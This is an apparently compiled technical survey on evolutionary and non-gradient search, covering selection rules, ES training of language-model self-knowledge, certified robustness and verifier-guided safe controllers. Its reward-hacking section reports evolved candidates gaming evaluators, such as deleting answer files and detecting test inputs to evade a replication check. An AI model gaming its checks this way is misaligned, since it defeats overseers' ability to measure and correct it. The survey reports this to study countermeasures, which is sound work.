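The method never trades task performance against constraint violation, and on nine test problems it repeatedly came closer to the true optimum than earlier methods had. Its weakness is that it ranks any acceptable candidate above every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable one is very bad at the task, so an engineer who needs 90% accuracy has to make that a constraint too.

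A lexicographic order ranks the goals and uses each lower goal only to break ties in those above it. Exact ties in accuracy are rare, so a designer may treat small differences as ties.

Lexicase selection considers test cases one at a time instead of adding up their scores. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) describes the method as shuffling the cases, keeping only the candidates that do best on the first case, then those that do best on the second, and so on until one candidate remains. If several survive every case, it picks one at random. It reshuffles the cases for each parent, so a specialist that solves a rarely solved case is sometimes selected. For real-valued scores, the epsilon-lexicase variant also keeps candidates that come close to the best.

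Pareto ranking keeps the goals separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The search favours candidates that no other dominates, which together form the Pareto front. According to *Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Regression* (2019), every parent chosen by lexicase selection is also nondominated when each test case is treated as a goal. According to the same paper, researchers commonly use Pareto methods with a small set of goals, whereas lexicase can handle hundreds of test cases.

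These rules give different winners among the four classifiers:

| Rule | Comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, R = 1 | A 92, B 90, C 91, D 80 | A |
| Penalty, R = 5 | A 80, B 86, C 67, D 80 | B |
| Penalty, R = 20 | A 35, B 71, C −23, D 80 | D |
| Deb's three rules | Only D has no violation | D |
| Lexicographic, accuracy first | C has the highest accuracy | C |
| The same, ignoring gaps of up to 3 points | A and C tie, and A has the smaller violation | A |
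| Lexicase, on accuracy and four pass/fail regions | D 42%, C 33%, A 17%, B 8% of selections | Varies |
| Pareto, on accuracy and total violation | No candidate dominates another | None |

Pareto ranking leaves the final choice to a person, who can see how much each gain in safety reduces accuracy. It still rules out poor candidates. For example, B would dominate a fifth classifier with 90% accuracy and a total violation of 2.

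An evolution strategy (ES) needs a number for every candidate, which can be derived from a full ranking. *EA4LLM* (2025), which applies ES to language models, can replace the scores with ranks spaced evenly from −1 to 1. Rankings from Deb's rules or a lexicographic order could be used in an ES update the same way.

The weights in a penalty reflect judgements about which errors matter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests at 50 and missed attacks at 5, because attacks are rare and frequent false alarms would annoy many users. A classifier designed by an evolutionary system raised false alarms on only 0.1% of short ordinary requests, but it missed 32% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.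 Other weights would favour a different decision threshold, and perhaps a different classifier.

### Training a language model to know what it knows

The self-knowledge goal in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* depends on two separate answers, one to a factual question and one about whether the model knows the answer. The paper's method, ESMA, scores the pair jointly:

| Factual answer | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
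|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

The score gives one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate self-report. The researchers also tested each part alone on a model with 1.5 billion weights. When only accurate self-reports were rewarded, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every factual question, which made its claim not to know true every time. A smaller step size prevented this collapse, but accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%, compared with 41.9% under the joint score.

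The researchers found these separate answers awkward for gradient training. In supervised training, a program can mark the factual answer right or wrong and use the result as the label for the self-report. The gradient then changes how the model reports its knowledge but doesn't flow back through the factual answer that produced the label. ES avoids this problem by scoring each noisy copy on both answers together.

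The paper's claim that backpropagation can't handle this goal is too strong. Reinforcement learning also treats the joint score as a plain number, and the paper's own experiments show that GRPO, the gradient-based method described earlier, works fairly well.

To measure self-knowledge, the researchers used a statistic called d′. It compares how often the model says "yes, I know" when its answer is right (the hit rate) with how often it says so when the answer is wrong (the false alarm rate):

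d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that says "yes" to 70% of the questions it gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 0.91. If the two rates are equal, d′ is 0. Simple agreement between answers and self-reports is easier to inflate, since a model that gets 90% of questions right can reach 90% agreement by always saying "yes".

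Training used 32 noisy copies per round, 256 questions per copy and 750 rounds, or about 6.1 million scored pairs. Across five models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, d′ rose from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. For the two Qwen2.5 models that the researchers also trained with other methods, the results were:

| Training method | d′, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 1.5B | d′, 3B model | Accuracy, 3B |
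|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% | 0.29 | 35.7% |
| Supervised | 0.40 | 38.8% | not tested | not tested |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 0.38 | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 0.87 | 35.0% |
| ES | 0.93 | 41.9% | 1.02 | 51.2% |

On the smaller model, GRPO also used 4.3 times as much computation as ES. But GRPO sampled only four answers per question, so a stronger setup might narrow the gap. The untrained 3B model was less accurate than the 1.5B one, which suggests that some of the 3B model's large accuracy gain came from following the answer format better.

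The skill carried over to new settings. When a single new prompt allowed the 3B model to say "I don't know" instead of answering, its choice to answer or abstain matched its actual knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60% before training. In another experiment, the researchers taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events, then trained it with ESMA on only ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy on them barely changed. PPO and GRPO erased the invented facts before self-knowledge improved. This result conflicts with the finding that ES causes more forgetting than GRPO, so how much a model forgets probably depends on the task and settings as well as the method.

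### How many tests it takes to rank two candidates

A score measured on a sample of tests is partly luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how large the error can be. In the form given by *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities* (2014), the average of t results between 0 and 1 lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

of the true average. Suppose two networks have true pass rates of 80% and 85%. Estimating each to within 2.5 points at 95% confidence takes about 2,950 tests. Halving the gap between the networks would quadruple the number.

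This bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution of results. Ranking the better network first 95% of the time takes only about 310 independent tests per network. Giving both networks the same tests reduces the number further, because tests that both pass or both fail no longer add noise to the comparison. If 7% of the tests are passed only by the better network and 2% only by the worse one, about 95 shared tests are enough.

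The top scorer in a large population often owes part of its score to luck. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes this problem in an evolutionary search over code-writing systems built from small language models. Each generation used 25 problems, so one lucky success added four percentage points to a candidate's score. Scores fell by 5% to 7% when averaged over five fresh runs. The researchers recommend averaging three to five runs per candidate during the search, or removing randomness from the model's answers.

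A search can improve without testing every candidate fully. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) tested the first ten candidates on all 300 items and later ones on only 60. The search kept improving as long as the 60 items were informative and the scores stayed comparable.

Using a random subset of the tests in each generation of lexicase selection saves computation, which allows more generations. However, *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) warns that a subset may omit a whole category of tests, and the candidates that specialise in that category may then disappear.

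### When a cheap check should come first

A screening check is useful if it is much faster than the full check and rarely rejects a candidate that would have passed. An adversarial attack is ideal for screening candidates before verification, because any valid counterexample proves that the property is false. Suppose an attack takes one second per candidate, a verifier takes one minute, and the attack eliminates 900 of 1,000 candidates. Screening and verification then take just under two hours in total, compared with nearly 17 hours for verifying all 1,000.

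Most proxies can both pass bad candidates and reject good ones. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) searches for new reinforcement learning algorithms, and one full evaluation takes 4 to 10 GPU-hours. It first trains each candidate for 50,000 steps with one random seed, then the more promising ones for 200,000 steps with two seeds. Only the best five get a million steps with three seeds. An algorithm that learns slowly at first but would end up the best could be rejected in the first round.

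Racing reduces this risk by using the results so far to decide when to stop testing. *AdaEva* (2026) gives every candidate a minimum number of tests. After each further round, it uses a statistical test to remove candidates that are clearly worse and keeps those too close to separate.

### Satisfying the score but missing the goal

Selection favors any solution that raises the score, including ones the designer never considered. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of this.

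In one account, neural networks were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. High-scoring networks evolved with almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experiment had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by alternating between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem.

Another example concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution. Its fitness function for a sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In a different experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every candidate received full marks.

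The third case is harder to fix. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so his system tested each mutant separately and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to use their speed-boosting behaviour only part of the time, and some of these passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

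Similar failures still occur. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's stored context to keep when memory is limited. One evolved program was able to keep everything because the evaluator did not check that the selection fitted the memory budget.

A search that changes only a network's weights can't delete files, but it can exploit patterns in the tests, as the food experiment shows. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applies an existing list of five AI safety problems to evolution:

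- Reward hacking: all the cases above are examples.
- Negative side effects: a candidate achieves the goal but causes harm that the score leaves out. The loss of other abilities in some ES-trained language models resembles this.
- Scalable oversight: the accurate check costs too much to run on every candidate, and a cheap substitute is easier to exploit.
- Safe exploration: a mutated version of a safe robot controller may be dangerous to test on a real robot.
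- Distributional shift: a network meets situations after training that its tests did not cover.

### Countermeasures

According to Lehman, researchers usually deal with reward hacking by trial and error. They notice an exploit, change the fitness function and run the search again. This eventually worked in the cases above, but Ofria's first repair led to a new exploit. This approach also requires someone to notice the exploit, which is harder when it looks like success.

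Designers can close some loopholes in advance by preventing candidates from changing the test. *Progress over Points* (2025) evolves programs that train language models quickly. Its evaluator supplies the training data, validation data and loss function for each run, overriding any changes the program has made to them.

Limiting what the search can change also helps against reward hacking. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that hacking was significantly more frequent and harder to spot when a language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits.

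Another option is to inspect high-scoring candidates before they reproduce. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) have a second AI agent read each candidate program and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents, which stops an exploit with an inflated score from spreading through the population. They also found that more capable models produced exploits more often, so the need for such checks is likely to grow. Weights are much harder to read than code, however, so a reviewer of neural networks would have to rely mainly on further behavioural tests.

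The self-knowledge experiments provide some of the clearest evidence for changing the score itself, because the researchers ran the same method with and without the correctness term. Adding that term removed the incentive for false claims of ignorance, and accuracy stayed close to its original level.

Lehman suggests involving people more directly, for example by letting them choose which candidates reproduce. People tire of this quickly, so a model trained on their choices might have to make most of the decisions. A search could exploit that model too. Lehman also proposes using evolution to generate varied test situations that expose hidden flaws. Earlier work had evolved a wide range of images that a classifier confidently mislabelled.

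## Can search train networks whose robustness can be proved?

Non-gradient search can train networks whose robustness can be proved, but so far only very small ones. The main evidence comes from an evolution strategy that optimises a verifier's bounds. On most of the networks tested, a gradient-based method that uses the same smoothing idea does as well or better with far less computation.

A network can withstand strong attacks even when a verifier can prove little about its robustness. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), an adversarially trained network correctly classified 73% of CIFAR-10 test images under a strong set of attacks, with changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The figure was 64.4% for a network of the same architecture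 that De Palma trained for provable robustness.

### Training on an upper bound

The ideal loss for robustness is the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed change to the input can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack finds, which may be lower than the worst-case loss. Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss and minimises that bound. If the bound is low, the worst-case loss must be low too. The bound is usually a formula in the weights, so backpropagation can differentiate it.

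The simplest relaxation is interval bounds, the range-tracking described earlier. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds b, input ranges with centres c and half-widths r give output ranges with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. The method then applies the ReLU to both ends of each range.

DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to a relaxation called CROWN, keeps track of how units depend on each other. It bounds each unit by two linear functions, one below and one above. For a ReLU whose input p can range from a negative l to a positive u, these are

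λp ≤ ReLU(p) ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

The slope λ is 1 if u > −l and 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the two lines small. DeepPoly substitutes these lines backward through the layers until each bound depends only on the network's input.

As an example, take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and output

m = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(2x + 1) + 1.

Let m be the margin by which the correct class beats the only other class. The network is robust if m stays positive.

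| Quantity | Interval bounds | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| x + 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| ReLU(x + 2) | 1 to 3 | exactly x + 2 |
| 2x + 1 | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
| ReLU(2x + 1) | 0 to 3 | from 2x + 1 to 1.5x + 1.5 |
| m | −1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

The true range of m is 1 to 2.5, so the network is robust, and DeepPoly proves it. Interval bounds fail to prove it because, as in the earlier ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) example, they combine values that no single input produces together.

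The usual classification loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). It is 1.31 at the interval bound of −1 and 0.31 at the DeepPoly bound of 1, which here is also the true worst case. Training on interval bounds therefore penalises this network heavily even though it is already robust. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to shrink the weights, since |W| sets the width of the ranges. However, smaller weights can make the network less accurate on ordinary images.

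### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with tighter bounds can produce worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. They trained the same network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with several relaxations, and used each relaxation to certify the network it had trained. Every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Interval bounds, the loosest relaxation, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while DeepPoly, the tightest on their measure, gave 70.2%.

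They also prove that a shortage of good networks cannot explain this when one relaxation is strictly tighter than another. The tighter relaxation can prove everything about the looser one's best network that the looser one can, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with it. A relaxation called hBox is strictly tighter than interval bounds, yet training with it reached only 83.7%, so gradient descent must have missed better networks.

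One cause is that the bounds can jump. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with one neuron, y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1. The ReLU's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. When w is between −1 and 0, the negative part of this range is at least as long as the positive part, so DeepPoly sets λ, the slope of its lower line, to 0, and its lower bound on y is 1. When w is just above 0, DeepPoly sets λ to 1. The lower line is then x + w, which has a minimum of w − 1, so the lower bound on y drops from 1 to w, which is close to 0.

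The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0. The true minimum of y is 1 on both sides of w = 0, and interval bounds give this value exactly. DeepPoly is tighter than interval bounds on most networks, but it chooses λ to minimise an area, which does not always give the best final bound.

Suppose training minimizes this lower bound, starting from w = 0.3. The slope is 1, so gradient descent reduces w and the bound falls toward 0. If a step takes w below 0, the bound jumps to 1 and its slope becomes zero, so gradient descent cannot move w back.

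Jovanović and colleagues also blame sensitivity, meaning how intricately the bounds respond to changes in the weights. If the first layer's weights shift steadily in one direction, interval bounds change along straight-line segments. DeepPoly's bounds contain the ratio u/(u − l) at each uncertain ReLU, and substitution through many layers multiplies these ratios into complicated functions with many local optima. The DeepZ relaxation has the same ratios but no jumps, and reached only 69.8% on the same MNIST network.

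Jovanović and colleagues tried many ways to repair the relaxations, but none produced a relaxation that trained better networks than interval bounds. For example, fixing DeepPoly's λ at 1 for uncertain ReLUs removes the jump at w = 0, but creates another where a ReLU switches off completely. It also makes the bounds slightly looser.

### An evolution strategy on the smoothed bound

Balauca and colleagues kept the relaxation unchanged and smoothed the loss by averaging it over noisy copies of the weights, the same average that an evolution strategy optimises. In the one-neuron example with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, the average bound is 0.71 at w = −0.05, 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.22 at w = 0.17, where it is lowest. A method that follows this average can cross the jump from either side. It stops a little to the right of the jump because noisy copies that fall to the left have worse bounds.

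The non-gradient method is PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), an evolution strategy. For each noise vector ε, it measures the loss with ε added to the weights (L⁺) and with ε subtracted (L⁻), then moves the weights against the sum of ε(L⁺ − L⁻) over all noise vectors. PGPE also uses these losses to adjust the noise's standard deviation σ during training.

Each loss came from a relaxation's bounds on a batch of training images. The population was 256, or 128 pairs, and σ started at 0.001. Because PGPE is slow, every run began from an adversarially trained network. The networks had only about 5,200 weights for MNIST and 6,800 for CIFAR-10. To compare the relaxations fairly, the researchers checked every trained network with the same complete verifier instead of the relaxation used to train it.

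The table gives certified accuracy in percent. CROWN-IBP is a relaxation that needs less compute and uses interval bounds inside the network and DeepPoly for the final output.

| Dataset and radius | Bound used in training | Gradients | PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Interval | 91.23 | 87.02 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 |
| | DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Interval | 77.23 | 74.00 |
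| | CROWN-IBP | 70.55 | 71.95 |
| | DeepPoly | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval | 37.69 | 34.09 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 35.75 | 37.51 |
| | DeepPoly | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval | 25.72 | 21.75 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 22.66 | 21.40 |
| | DeepPoly | 22.97 | 22.19 |

Interval bounds perform best in all four settings when networks are trained with gradients, but DeepPoly performs best in all four when they are trained with PGPE. This reversal is the strongest part of the result, because all the PGPE runs in a setting used the same method and the same kind of starting network. It supports the view that the shape of the loss, rather than the tightness of the bounds, had limited DeepPoly's performance under gradient training.

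Switching the interval loss from gradients to PGPE lowered certified accuracy by three to four points. This loss has no jumps for smoothing to remove, so smoothing could not offset PGPE's disadvantage. For DeepPoly, the benefit of smoothing outweighed this disadvantage in three of the four settings.

PGPE with DeepPoly beat the best gradient result only at the two smaller radii, by 0.3 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10. The gain in clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) was larger. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, clean accuracy was 54.17%, compared with 48.05% for gradient training with interval bounds.

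At 8/255, PGPE with DeepPoly scored 3.5 points below interval bounds with gradients, and also below DeepPoly with gradients. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii leave many ReLUs uncertain, so a verifier can only handle a network trained under the strong constraint that interval bounds impose. That does not fully explain the result for this small network, whose certified accuracy and accuracy under attack were both 22.19%. The verifier had proved robustness for every image that survived the attacks, so the network's lack of robustness limited its score, and easier proofs would not have raised it.

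PGPE and gradient training are harder to compare because they started from different networks. The gradient runs began from random weights, set by a scheme designed for interval training, while PGPE began from a network already adversarially trained to resist attacks. In a separate MNIST test of population size, the starting network had a certified accuracy of 94.02% before PGPE, which raised it to 94.19% with a population of 256 and 94.50% with a population of 1,024. Most of the certified accuracy in that test therefore came from adversarial training. De Palma's much larger network shows that this starting point becomes less useful as networks grow, since a verifier could prove almost nothing about that network.

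In the same test, computation rose from 304 GPU-hours with a population of 256 to 1,192 with a population of 1,024. By comparison, ordinary interval training of an MNIST network about 30 times larger takes ten minutes on one GPU.

### Training with alpha-CROWN

DeepPoly remains sound for any slope λ between 0 and 1. Alpha-CROWN therefore tunes the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible, instead of choosing them to minimise the area of the relaxation. Balauca and colleagues treat alpha-CROWN as non-differentiable because it computes the bound through an optimisation procedure. They used it to demonstrate an advantage that only PGPE has, which is that it can train a network without differentiating the bound.

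To keep the computation manageable, they used an MNIST network with just 1,100 weights and a single tuning step. The step moved each slope from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. These were the results at a radius of 0.1:

| Bound and method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval, gradients | 89.76% | 82.46% |
| DeepPoly, gradients | 89.24% | 68.47% |
| DeepPoly, PGPE | 91.94% | 85.00% |
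| Alpha-CROWN, PGPE | 92.15% | 85.15% |

PGPE added 16.5 points to DeepPoly's certified accuracy here, its largest gain in any of the experiments. Alpha-CROWN then added only 0.15 points, or 15 of the 10,000 test images, which could be due to chance, and it took more than three times the GPU-hours per pass through the data.

The run shows that PGPE can train with alpha-CROWN, but it doesn't rule out training with gradients. Once the tuning step has set the slopes, the bound is an ordinary formula in the weights, so a program could hold the slopes fixed and differentiate the bound. The experiment did not include a gradient-trained alpha-CROWN network for comparison.

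### Smoothing with gradients

Balauca and colleagues' second method, randomised gradient smoothing, also adds noise to the weights, but it computes the gradient at each noisy copy by backpropagation and averages the results. Two copies per step were enough, so training took about twice as long as ordinary DeepPoly training. They estimate that it was up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

In theory, this shortcut has a serious flaw, as the one-neuron example shows. At w = −0.05 with σ = 0.1, 31% of copies land to the right of the drop, where the slope is 1, and the rest land where it is 0. The average slope is 0.31, so gradient descent reduces w and moves away from the minimum. The smoothed bound's slope there is actually about −3.2, because raising w sends more copies over the drop. PGPE uses the copies' scores, which include the effect of the drop, while averaging their gradients leaves it out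 entirely.

In practice the flaw mattered only on the smallest network, which had 1,100 weights. There PGPE reached a certified accuracy of 85.00%, compared with 82.66% for randomised gradient smoothing. Randomised gradient smoothing did slightly better on the larger MNIST network (91.88% against 91.53%) and also did better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (41.14% against 38.95%). This is probably because PGPE's 128 pairs of noise vectors can move the weights in at most 128 independent directions per step, whereas each gradient covers all 6,800 weights.

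Randomised gradient smoothing also scaled to networks that PGPE could not handle. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 1.25 million weights, it reached 59.34% using DeepPoly, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP, a leading gradient method, on the same architecture. The 17-million-weight networks common in this field were still too large, because DeepPoly's bounds take too much computation on them even without smoothing.

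These larger experiments also weaken the paradox. On a CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 weights, plain gradient descent reached 53.16% with DeepPoly and 45.36% with interval bounds. Smoothing raised the DeepPoly figure to 54.91%. So at small radii, tight bounds can outperform looser interval bounds without smoothing if the network is large enough and a complete verifier does the final check.

At large radii, the smoothed version still performed poorly. The same architecture reached 25.25% at 8/255, compared with 29.12% for interval training. Starting from the interval-trained network raised the result to 29.25%, barely better than the starting network.

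### Certified training in 2026

The strongest methods for ReLU networks have taken a different route around the paradox. They keep the loose interval bounds, which are easy to optimise, and mix them with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack).

This mixture is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the robustness guarantee comes from the complete verifier that checks the finished network. Increasing α makes the network easier to verify but leaves less room for accuracy.

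De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds an adversarially trained teacher network and trains the new network, the student, to imitate the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, in which the student imitates the teacher's output probabilities instead. In both methods the teacher is almost impossible to certify, but the interval part of the loss keeps the student verifiable.

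In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) improved existing methods by tuning their settings more thoroughly. The next table compares some of these results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with those of the smoothing methods.

| Training method | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly with PGPE | 6,800 | 54.17% | 38.95% |
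| DeepPoly with randomised gradient smoothing | 6,800 | 54.93% | 41.14% |
| DeepPoly with randomised gradient smoothing | 1.25 million | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 17 million | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CC-Dist, from De Palma | 17 million | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues | 17 million | 79.21% | 65.08% |

Much of the 26-point gap between PGPE and AD-CERT comes from network size, so the gap is weak evidence of how good the two training methods are. It does show how much an engineer loses by choosing a method that works only on tiny networks.

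The last three rows are too close to rank. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, nearly five points below De Palma's figure. Researchers in this field also commonly tune settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. Their results were worse when they tuned on separate validation images, so published scores overstate how well these methods work on new data.

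At 8/255, progress has nearly stopped for ReLU networks. AD-CERT reached 35.84%, only half a point above the 35.35% that Kaulen and colleagues obtained with well-tuned interval training, a 2018 method. The best result in Melis and colleagues' comparison, 40.39%, came from SortNet, which uses an architecture designed for robustness.

### What is left for search

Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a non-gradient search, to tune the settings for gradient-descent training, such as the learning rate, the radius used in training and the weight on the interval loss. For each network trained this way, the search received only two scores, clean accuracy and the share of images that fast, loose verifiers could certify. It fitted a statistical model to the scores so far and used the model to choose the next settings to try.

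The search trained 300 networks for each method and benchmark, and sent only the best to a complete verifier. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 from 27.73% to 30.67%, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT. It also raised MTL-IBP's clean accuracy from 35.97% to 39.75%. Gradient descent trains the millions of weights, and the search chooses only a small number of settings. That number does not grow with the network, so this kind of search avoids the main weakness of PGPE.

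Balauca and colleagues propose searching over the weights themselves by using PGPE with other non-differentiable bounds, such as those from verifiers that split a problem into cases or from relaxations that treat several neurons together. They suggest applying this to small networks for safety-critical uses, such as aircraft control and embedded medical devices. Even for small networks, the verifier would have to be fast, because it runs on every candidate.

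Gradients are harder to obtain when a network controls a machine and the property concerns its behaviour over time. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes systems that combine evolution strategies with statistical or Bayesian model checking, which estimates from simulated runs how likely a controller is to meet a safety requirement.

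## Can a verifier's results guide the search for a safe controller?

A controller is a network that chooses a machine's actions from its sensor readings. A verifier can help a search find a safe controller by measuring how much each candidate violates a safety rule, or by supplying counterexamples to test candidates against. Researchers have tried both, but the main method for neural networks only estimates safety from samples, and the searches that end in a proof have produced short formulas instead of networks.

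### From a safety rule to a violation rate

A safety rule for a controller can be written in the verifier's standard form, as a set of inputs and the outputs permitted for them. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone boat that must not turn left in certain positions near the shore. The rule applies when each of seven sensor readings is within a given range, such as 0.1 to 0.2 for the first. The network scores three actions and takes the one with the highest score, so an output is permitted if at least one other action scores higher than turning left.

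Marzari and colleagues point out that a yes/no verdict is the same for a network with one small unsafe region as for a network with many.

For example, suppose a robot has a wall on its left. Its only input is the distance to the wall, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and it must not turn left anywhere in that range. Controller A turns left when the distance is above 0.7, and controller B when it is above 0.98. Both fail the proof, so they get the same pass/fail score, and a mutation that moves A's threshold from 0.7 to 0.75 doesn't change A's score. The violation rate is 30% for A and 2% for B, and the mutation lowers A's rate to 25%. A search that uses the violation rate can therefore rank B above A, and the mutated A above the original.

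Pore, Corsi and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, 2021) compute the violation rate by splitting the input region into pieces and bounding every action's score on each piece. If the forbidden action's highest possible score is below another action's lowest, the whole piece is safe. If its lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, the whole piece violates the rule. Otherwise the program splits the piece again. With tight bounds, cutting controller A's region into eighths proves five pieces safe and two unsafe, and leaves one undecided. The violation rate must be between 25% and 37.5%, and each further split of the undecided piece halves the gap.

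Pore and colleagues applied this to a simulated surgical robot that lifts fat tissue to expose a kidney tumour. They trained one controller with a penalty for leaving a safe workspace and one without. Averaged over 11 safety rules, the violation rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it, and the two controllers exposed the tumour about equally well. The controller trained with the penalty still broke the rule that protects the spinal column on 24.4% of that rule's region, compared with 91.4% for the other. The researchers measured the violation rate only after training, so it did not guide the learning.

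The violation rate gives every input in the region equal weight. If the robot in the example spends most of its time at distances above 0.98, controller B is dangerous despite its 2% rate. Pore and colleagues describe the rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a rule, which is true only if the machine encounters violating inputs no more often than their share of the region. Their surgical controller rarely encountered such inputs in 1,000 simulated episodes.

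### Graded verdicts

The rate also counts harmless and dangerous violations equally. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) adds a verdict between safe and unsafe, called "abstract safe", for errors that an engineer has decided to tolerate. The method bounds each output, lists every answer that could rank first, and finds the strictest level of the safety hierarchy that contains them all.

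For example, a network that reads road signs might score "stop" between 1 and 3 and "yield" between 2 and 4 when part of the image changes. The ranges overlap, so the verifier can't determine which sign the network will choose. But if the score for "50 mph" stays below 2, the network will never choose it. Mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign is an error, but the car still treats the sign as a warning, so the verdict is abstract safe.

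The researchers tested a robot trained to follow a person without colliding. In one situation, the person walks toward the robot, which should back away quickly in a straight line. Under a patch of bright light or slight noise in the image, the verifier could guarantee only a tolerable response, such as backing away slowly while turning. Under simulated sensor damage, it could not guarantee even that, whereas an ordinary verifier would have given the same result in all three cases.

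Marzari and colleagues used these verdicts to analyse finished networks. A search could use them as a three-level score, though networks with the same verdict would score the same. Deciding whether a network is abstract safe is still NP-complete, as in ordinary verification. Computing the exact violation rate is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. This is a strong reason to estimate the rate in a search that must score every candidate.

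### Safety-Oriented Search

An early method that uses such an estimate during training is Safety-Oriented Search, from Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It runs alongside a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, usually PPO, which does most of the training. The search works as follows:

1. During training, the program stores the states in which the controller incurred a safety cost, for example by touching a hazard.
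2. At regular intervals, it makes several copies of the network and adds random noise to their weights, scaled by how strongly each weight affects the outputs in the stored unsafe states.
3. It runs the original and the copies in a simulator. It keeps the copies that earn at least as much reward as the original at no higher cost.
4. From these and the original, it picks the network with the lowest estimated violation rate. PPO continues training from there.

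In step 2, the program divides the noise for each weight w by the weight's sensitivity ω. This is the average size of ∂y/∂w, the rate at which an output y changes with the weight, over all outputs and a batch of unsafe states. Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 10, another has 0.1, and the noise for both is 0.01. The first weight then changes by 0.001 and the second by 0.1, and each change moves the outputs by about 0.01. A minimum value for ω prevents huge changes to weights that have almost no effect.

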